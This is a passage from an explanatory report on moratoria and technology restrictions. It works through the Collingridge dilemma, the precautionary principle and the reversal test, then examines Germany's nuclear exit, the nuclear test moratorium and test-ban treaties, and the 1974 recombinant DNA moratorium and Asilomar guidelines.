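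Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes can be corrected cheaply, watching for signs of error, and keeping alternatives available. In the worked example, cutting the possible loss from 20 to 5 raises the value of deploying now from 1 to 5.5, so the change is worth 4.5 to someone who would otherwise deploy at once. Collingridge considered nuclear power especially inflexible because the plants are large, expensive and slow to build.

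Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a different response in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They wanted researchers to think about possible consequences and consult the public while a technology is still taking shape, and to change course based on what they learn. This could provide some of the knowledge earlier, but it works only if the researchers are willing to change course and no competitor carries on without them.

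Collingridge may also have overstated both halves of the problem. Some dangers are clear early from a technology's purpose, such as a nuclear weapon's power to destroy a city. Governments also managed to remove lead from petrol after drivers worldwide had come to rely on it. But this took decades, during which lead kept poisoning people, so it fits his claim that late control is slow and costly.

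### Why restrictions persist

People come to depend on restrictions too. A ban on one product increases demand for its substitutes, and the companies that sell them will want to keep the ban. Regulators may gain staff and budgets to enforce it, and campaigners who fought for it may see any relaxation as a defeat. The people who would benefit from lifting it are often harder to organise, because many do not know that they would benefit.

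Officials also have reason to be too cautious. If they permit something harmful, there are victims and the press will ask who approved it, whereas few people notice if they forbid something useful. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, with plane and train accidents, which kill far fewer but provoke more emotion. Politicians respond to this difference, partly because they want to be re-elected.

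If research raises to 95% the probability that the technology in the example is safe, lifting the moratorium is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 to society. But an official who gets the full blame for any harm and only a tenth of the credit for any benefit would value lifting it at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, and would therefore keep the moratorium.

Skills also decay during a long ban, as experts retire, students choose other subjects, and suppliers close or make something else. If this reduced the eventual benefit from 10 to 6, waiting would be worth 2.2 instead of 5, even if governments lifted the moratorium promptly. The loss of expertise can also keep the ban in place, because fewer people remain who could show that the technology is safe.

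A long-lasting restriction may be justified if research has confirmed the danger. A government can try to keep a restriction from outlasting its need by stating in advance the conditions for lifting it, or by making it expire unless officials renew it. Automatic expiry makes a needless moratorium more likely to end, but it also raises the chance that a necessary one will end by accident or because officials are deadlocked. For a technology that could do permanent harm, a compulsory review with a deadline is probably safer than automatic expiry.

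### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN Earth Summit in 1992. The declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. It does not specify how much precaution to take. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

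A moratorium with a research programme would satisfy the Rio version and would also be the best choice in the worked example. Under the stricter version, the outcome depends on what counts as proof. If supporters of the technology must rule out all harm before anyone may use it, they will probably never succeed, and the moratorium will become permanent.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because restrictions carry risks too. A government that closes a nuclear plant to avoid an accident may have to burn more coal. In his view, the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others.

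In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the principle. It applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option already secures. They should then choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. These conditions do not hold in the worked example, which supplies probabilities and includes a benefit of 10 that is worth having. Applying the rule anyway would mean never deploying, because the worst outcome would then be 0, compared with −2 for waiting and −20 for deploying now. Gardiner's conditions are more plausible for dangers such as a lasting loss of the ability to restrain AI. Even there, the rule gives no clear answer if refusing the technology could also lead to disaster.

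### The reversal test

Bostrom, this time with the philosopher Toby Ord, wrote about the opposite error of favouring the present state of affairs simply because it is the present one. The economist Jack Knetsch had demonstrated this bias by giving some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offering each group the chance to swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had.

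In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is best, or at least why it is not worth changing. If they have no good explanation, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view. For example, someone who opposes cooling the planet by 1 °C would have to say whether another 1 °C of warming would be welcome. If not, they should explain why today's temperature is ideal or not worth changing.

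There may be a good reason to prefer the current climate, since farms, cities and ecosystems have adapted to it and a change in either direction would disrupt them. Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind, along with the costs of making a change and the risk that it will go wrong. People can give such reasons in debates over almost any planetary-scale technology, so the reversal test may settle little. Option value is also a reason to leave things as they are, but only until researchers have learned what they were waiting to find out.

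Bostrom and Ord also describe a stronger version, the double reversal test. They imagine that pollution in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a treatment to offset the effect. Years later, the pollution disappears. Keeping the treatment would now make people more intelligent than they were before the pollution. Anyone who would keep it cannot easily argue that greater intelligence would have been bad to begin with.

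We could apply the same method to a ban by asking whether people would withdraw the technology if they already had it. But if they would not, that wouldn't show that the ban was wrong, because stopping can do much more harm than never starting, as with termination shock.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany decided to give up nuclear power, postponed the exit, and then brought it forward again. The case is useful here because these reversals are well documented, but it is only a partial guide to decisions that affect the whole world, since Germany was deciding only for itself and other countries kept using nuclear power.

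In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens reached an agreement with Germany's electricity companies, and it became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance for the electricity it could still produce, equivalent to a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances between reactors, so there was no fixed closing date, but the government expected the last one to shut in the early 2020s. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years.

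An earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Within days, Merkel's government suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes for three months and took eight older reactors offline for checks. In May, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. The government still decided to close all the German plants, and the eight reactors never restarted. A moratorium meant to allow time for safety checks became a permanent exit, largely regardless of what the checks found.

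The remaining nine reactors closed in stages. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

The reversals also cost public money. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit but ruled that companies deserved compensation if they had invested in their plants after the 2010 extension or could no longer use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to the Swedish company Vattenfall.

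### What the exit cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost to society of closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. They used hourly data on power plants to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with actual output. They found that the closures reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, imports about 10 and gas plants about 8.

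They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. This includes $8.7 billion for more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, with each death valued at $7.9 million, and $1.8 billion for extra carbon emissions. By comparison, the Toulouse School of Economics puts the benefit of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at under $200 million a year.

The pollution figure is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air monitors near the power plants instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths roughly halved, to about $4.3 billion. This calculation counted only people living within 20 km of a plant. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

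Supporters of the exit argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power. After 2011 Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%, which Jarvis and colleagues equate to about 30 extra terawatt-hours a year by 2017. Even if the exit caused the whole increase, the extra electricity replaced only a little over half of the lost nuclear output. Mark Delucchi, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Grist, objected that everyone already knew coal was likely to be more harmful than nuclear power. He thought the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that air pollution was worth measuring because the debate had largely ignored it.

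At the low end of the published range, the exit costs €3 billion a year. Avoiding accidents would justify that cost only if the closed reactors had at least a 1% chance each year of an accident costing €300 billion. Critics can also dispute the value of avoiding an accident, since there is little data on rare disasters. The Toulouse School of Economics accepts that the researchers may have overestimated the costs and underestimated the benefits, but considers the gap too wide for this to matter. It also suspects that the government would have made the same decision even with these figures, because of the television pictures from Fukushima. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81% of Germans supported the exit.

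Some companies also had reason to accept the nuclear exit. It cut operating profits from nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year, but raised those from hard coal plants by 64% and from lignite plants by 17%. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, so these gains offset part of their loss.

### The restart debate in 2026

Friedrich Merz, Germany's conservative chancellor, regrets the nuclear exit but does not intend to reverse it. In March 2026 he called it "irreversible", according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es "irreversible"* (2026), although he agreed with the European Commission's president that reducing nuclear power in Europe had been a strategic mistake. His coalition agreement with the Social Democrats leaves the exit in place.

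The obstacle is largely political. Changing the law requires a majority in parliament, and the Social Democrats are opposed. Merz would therefore need the votes of the far-right AfD, and he has ruled out working with that party, according to *Merz*, an article from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Rainer Klute, a nuclear expert whom ERR also quotes, says engineers could still bring plants back into service for much less than the cost of new ones.

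A group of former plant managers and nuclear experts made the same case in a letter to Merz in June. They argued that the sites and staff were still available, and that restarting old reactors would preserve skills Germany would need for new kinds of reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They also conceded that the plants' operators have no interest in a restart under current rules. In November 2026 the expert council of R21, a conservative-liberal think tank, called for nuclear power to play a larger part in German energy policy, as Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports.

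Estimates of the cost of restarting reactors differ widely. *Jetzt räumt sogar Habecks Staatssekretär Vorteile der Kernkraft ein*, an article in the right-wing newspaper Junge Freiheit, quotes a former Hamburg politician who favours nuclear power. He cites a report by the Radiant Energy Group, which worked with a pro-nuclear association, to claim that five reactors could run again in about four years for €8.5 billion, or €1.7 billion each. The bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg estimated in 2025 that six would cost €21 billion to €42 billion, or €3.5 billion to €7 billion each, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein*.

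Because restarting reactors is expensive, someone can regret the closures and still oppose a return. Patrick Graichen, a senior energy official when the last reactors closed, recently acknowledged that keeping them open would have supplied more electricity at fairly low running costs. He would not call the exit a mistake, because he gives more weight to the risk of an accident, and he considers new reactors far too expensive. The closures had only a modest effect on prices in any case. The Halle Institute for Economic Research, which Berliner Zeitung also cites, estimated that wholesale electricity would have been 1% to 8% cheaper from mid-April to December 2023 if the last three reactors had kept running.

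The closed reactors are all at some stage of decommissioning. Radiant's report assumes dismantling will stop in January 2027, according to World Nuclear News. Radiant thinks even heavily dismantled plants could run again, so restarting them would remain possible for several more years. But it wants an early decision because further dismantling will do more damage.

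## Nuclear weapons tests: a broken moratorium and two treaties

Germany's nuclear exit mainly affected Germany, whereas a nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive material around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The American Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death.

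A large nuclear explosion carries debris into the stratosphere, where winds spread it for months or years before it falls to the ground. Strontium-90, one of the most worrying substances in the debris, behaves like calcium in the body. Cows ate contaminated grass, and children who drank their milk absorbed strontium-90 into their bones and teeth. Starting in December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected about 300,000 baby teeth. Children born there in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

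The explosions also released neutrons that turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide, so it enters almost all food. By 1964, carbon dioxide in Northern Hemisphere air contained nearly twice as much carbon-14 as before the tests.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the fallout killed. A 2001 US government study, cited by Burr and Montford, tentatively linked it to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 10,000 people, according to a passage from his memoirs quoted on sakharov.space. Atmospheric tests released about 440 megatons, which by his calculation would cause more than four million deaths, most of them spread over thousands of years. The estimate depends on the assumption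 that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm, which scientists still dispute.

### A moratorium without an agreement

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its tests, which put the United States under pressure to do the same. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

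President Dwight Eisenhower responded on 22 August with his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then extend the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. The conditions for extending the moratorium were clear, but meeting them required an inspection system that did not yet exist.

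The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to start negotiations on 31 October but not to stop testing on that date, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a US Energy Department history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to carry out tests in September and October. The United States and Britain then stopped, but the Soviet Union continued until 3 November. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its suspension for the time being.

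The moratorium consisted of three governments refraining from nuclear tests at the same time. It had no inspectors and no agreed end, and each government could leave when it liked. The three also hadn't agreed on exactly what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos ran safety experiments that sometimes released a small amount of fission energy, according to the laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments*.

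New evidence soon made agreement harder. The Geneva experts had judged how well their system could detect underground tests largely from a single explosion. The United States set off several more underground in October 1958, and General Alfred Starbird's notes (*Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird*) report that the results suggested the system would work less well than the experts had thought. Burr and Montford add that this pessimism turned out to be mistaken. The two sides drew different conclusions from the new data, and American critics of a ban used it to argue that cheating would be easy.

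The United States extended its one-year testing suspension by two months, to the end of 1959. Two days before it expired, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the country would be "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption first. The Soviet Union had already said that it would not test again unless the Western powers did. Both sides continued to refrain from testing after the American pledge expired.

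France was not part of these negotiations, and it exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. By April 1961 it had carried out four tests. The Soviet Union complained that its opponents' ally was testing while it was not, and warned that further French tests might force it to resume its own.

Negotiators came close to an agreement in spring 1960. They planned to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, ban larger underground tests, and suspend smaller ones. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of settling the remaining questions at a summit in Paris collapsed.

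### Why the moratorium ended

When talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet Union proposed that a committee of one Soviet, one Western and one neutral member run the inspection system instead of a single administrator. It also wanted all major decisions to be unanimous, which would have let it block any inspection of its territory. President John F. Kennedy told Khrushchev in Vienna in June that the US Senate would never approve such a treaty. Khrushchev replied that he considered inspection a form of espionage.

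Both leaders faced pressure to resume testing. In February, the American military chiefs had urged Kennedy to resume tests if there was no agreement within 60 days. In a July opinion poll, Americans favoured resuming tests by more than two to one. At the end of that month, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that Soviet scientists wanted to test and that the crisis over Berlin had strengthened their case. He claimed that he was still holding off a decision.

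In fact he had told his weapons scientists earlier in July that tests would resume. Sakharov was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security, but then obeyed orders and helped prepare them.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, citing Western threats over Germany and the French tests, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. The US government knew of the announcement in advance from intelligence and published a reply about two hours after the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no new inspections. The Soviet Union exploded two more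 bombs over the next two days.

Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. "We couldn't possibly sit back and do nothing at all," he told advisers that day, according to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, whom Ogle quotes. The first of these tests took place in Nevada on 15 September, but the United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

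Time magazine reported shock in Africa and Asia at the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. Lawrence Borha, a Nigerian trade union leader, pointed out that Moscow had claimed solidarity with Africans in their campaign against the French tests. Khrushchev defended the decision to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a necessary answer to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961).

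### What each side had prepared

The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the British Foreign Office argued that Soviet officials must have been preparing the tests while still negotiating, because tests took so long to arrange. The pace of the tests and Khrushchev's July decision support this inference, but it is unclear how much the Soviet Union had prepared before July.

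The United States had let much of its own testing capacity lapse, largely dismantling its Pacific test site and the organisation that ran tests there. In Nevada, however, it had built eight or ten underground sites that could take full-scale explosions. Officials justified some of this work as preparation for seismic research, a real programme that was also a convenient cover. The laboratories kept most of their experienced staff, and by May 1961 Los Alamos had five devices available for testing.

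The need for secrecy limited this work. General Austin Betts, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons programme, warned that public knowledge of the preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. Officials therefore put off drilling new vertical shafts and ordering special cable. Even so, reporters who toured the Nevada site in July 1961 published stories about its new tunnels. Early in August, before the Soviet announcement, Kennedy's staff requested a standby plan for resuming tests, according to the State Department's document list *August 1961*.

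The moratorium therefore hurt the United States, the more open country, more than the Soviet Union. The United States could resume underground testing within two weeks of the Soviet test, but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. According to Time's *the atom decision to test*, Kennedy concluded that any future agreement should include inspections to detect preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves. Such inspections would have required even more access to Soviet territory than Khrushchev had refused.

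No government in the test-ban talks is known to have carried out a full nuclear test for almost three years. Supporters of the moratorium could fairly say that it had kept a great deal of fallout out of the air, even without inspectors. Critics could say that the Soviet Union had chosen when to end it and had used that advantage.

### How the 1963 treaty avoided the inspection dispute

The disagreement about inspections was almost entirely about underground tests, because distant instruments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere but may confuse an underground one with an earthquake. American negotiators originally wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check about a fifth of the seismic events that instruments could not identify, but the Soviet Union offered three.

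Those figures imply about 100 unidentified events a year. If five were secret tests and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, 20 visits would give them a 68% chance of finding at least one test, and three visits would give them a 14% chance. Good intelligence would improve both chances, and even a 14% chance of exposure might deter a government from testing. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, while Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. They also disagreed about how the inspections should work. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

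A treaty that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. The United States had proposed versions of such a treaty since 1959, but Khrushchev rejected them until late spring 1963. Several things seem to have changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech calling for better relations, which Khrushchev praised. Both leaders also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China.

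The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised to continue testing underground and to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. The treaty therefore ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground.

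Any party can propose an amendment to the treaty, but it passes only if a majority of the parties support it, including all three original signatories, each of which therefore has a veto. In 1991 a conference of the parties considered extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed. A party can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk, though none has ever done so.

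### France, China and the carbon-14 record

France and China did not join the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere after it took effect in October 1963. France tested in the Pacific from 1966 until September 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out its last atmospheric test in October 1980.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court ruled the next year that the case no longer had a purpose, because French leaders had publicly promised to stop atmospheric tests and those promises were legally binding. A voluntary statement can become an obligation if a government makes it publicly and intends others to rely on it. Eisenhower had avoided such an obligation in 1959 by reserving the right to resume testing.

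French and Chinese tests added to the fallout but were much smaller in scale than those of 1961 and 1962. The United Nations' committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than 95% by 2000.

The tests raised the share of carbon-14 in atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1964, the share in the Northern Hemisphere was about 90% above its level before the tests. This excess fell to about 27% by 1980 and 9% by 2000, halving roughly every ten years, and had disappeared by around 2020.

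Radioactive decay explains almost none of this decline, because carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years. Most of the extra carbon-14 moved from the air into the oceans, plants and soil, where it will remain radioactive for thousands of years. Burning fossil fuels also lowered carbon-14's share of the carbon in the air by adding carbon dioxide that contains none.

The fallout also contained iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer. It has a half-life of eight days, so it disappeared within a few months of each explosion. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years. After the treaty, much less of it landed on pastures, so its level in milk fell within a few years, but some of what people had already absorbed stayed in their bones for decades.

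### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a ban covering underground tests began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text, objecting that it set no timetable for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons and that the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it.

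Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, so India could no longer block its adoption alone. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. But the treaty could not enter into force until 44 named states had ratified it, and India could still block it because it was one of them.

Britain, Russia and China were the main supporters of this rule. They did not want to give up testing permanently while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. To avoid naming only those three, negotiators listed the 44 states that had taken part in the talks and that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors. A demanding rule also suited any government that was in no hurry to accept the treaty's obligations.

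By 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its stated aim was to match the position of the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia remains a signatory and finished building its part of the treaty's monitoring network after withdrawing its ratification.

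The earlier calculation for 44 parties assumed that each decides independently, but some of these refusals are linked. Pakistan is unlikely to join without India, and many observers think China is waiting for the United States. Under a three-quarters rule, the treaty would have needed only 33 ratifications, fewer than the 35 still in place, so it would be in force. It still would not bind several of the countries most likely to test.

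### American statements since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. The order was unclear. In the arms control podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions, while others thought he meant missiles. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not resolve this.

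Almost a year later, the White House had still not clarified its position, according to Kommersant. President Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would carry out a full nuclear test if the United States did, and officials received instructions to prepare the Novaya Zemlya test site in the Arctic as a precaution. By October 2026, neither country had openly resumed nuclear test explosions.

Early in 2026 the United States also accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Seismic data from that day are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and laboratories, and can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It may miss a much smaller one, or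 be unable to distinguish it from a conventional explosion or an earthquake. On-site inspections could help settle such cases, but they will be available only once the treaty enters into force.

A country might also hide a larger test by exploding the bomb in a big underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. American critics of a test ban made this argument as early as 1959. In 2026 the US government blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to study the signals such a test would produce (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

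### Has the treaty worked without entering into force?

The Arms Control Association calls the treaty one of the most successful agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests in the half century before it and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. No signatory has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since signing.

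The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not explain the whole decline in testing, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped before it existed. They had plenty of data from earlier tests, and computer models and laboratory experiments made new tests less necessary. The end of the Cold War also reduced the demand for new weapons. India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty, but neither has tested since 1998.

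The behaviour of France and China is better evidence that the treaty mattered. France had suspended testing in 1992 but resumed in 1995 for a final series that ended in January 1996. China's last test was in July 1996, less than two months before the General Assembly vote. Both governments apparently wanted to finish before a ban was agreed, which suggests they expected to respect it even before it became binding.

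Signing also has some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. But the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so lawyers can dispute whether this duty still applies to the United States. The threat of Russian retaliation may restrain the United States more than the treaty does.

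The present restraint is still stronger than the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, largely because a worldwide monitoring system can now detect all but very small or well-hidden tests. But there is no way to settle suspicions of a secret test. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary measures at their former test sites to show compliance, an idea that campaigners first proposed in 2005 and some governments dismissed as premature. Without such measures, Kommersant warns, the United States could announce that its own sensors had detected a secret Russian or Chinese test, and resume testing on the grounds that it was not the first to do so, before anyone could inspect the site.

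## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: moratoria that were lifted

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 ended when the Soviet Union broke it. Biologists who suspended some genetic experiments in 1974 agreed to end their moratorium about seven months later, after working out safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead.

Recombinant DNA research began in the early 1970s, when scientists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and insert the pieces into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A flask of bacteria could then make millions of copies of a gene from a frog or a fruit fly. But the bacterium the scientists used, *Escherichia coli*, commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A harmful gene might therefore spread far beyond the laboratory.

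### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but he dropped the idea after colleagues objected. Two years later he was shocked to find that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same type of experiment, according to Time's *Doomsday*. After the National Academy of Sciences asked for advice on the risks, Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 to discuss them.

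In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

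The letter set no end date. Scientists were to wait until they either understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, so the moratorium could end without proof that the experiments were harmless. Berg and colleagues also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. These plans gave the delay option value because scientists would learn while they waited.

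The eleven signatories wrote as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which had no enforcement power. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes it as widely accepted, which is the safer description because nobody inspected the laboratories. It probably helped that few groups could do the experiments, that leaders of the field had signed, and that the meeting was only months away.

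### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, some from Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists. Environmental groups and laboratory technicians had no representatives. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until a wider range of people could take part in the decision.

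The participants disagreed about whether to lift the moratorium, but they agreed more easily on how much protection each experiment needed. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory through measures ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. The biologist Sydney Brenner also pressed for biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If one barrier failed, the other might still prevent an escape.

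The participants then matched the level of containment to the estimated risk, which they graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because it might include viruses that could infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals needed less. They also thought nobody should yet do certain experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

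The evening before the vote, the lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. Only a handful of people voted against the organisers' statement. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the Berg letter but now thought restrictions unnecessary. The executive committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), on 20 May.

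### How the NIH relaxed its guidelines

In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines that were in some respects stricter than the Asilomar statement. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required a strain in which no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. Developing such a strain took longer than the scientists at Asilomar had expected, and the NIH did not certify one until December 1976. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but private companies were free to ignore them.

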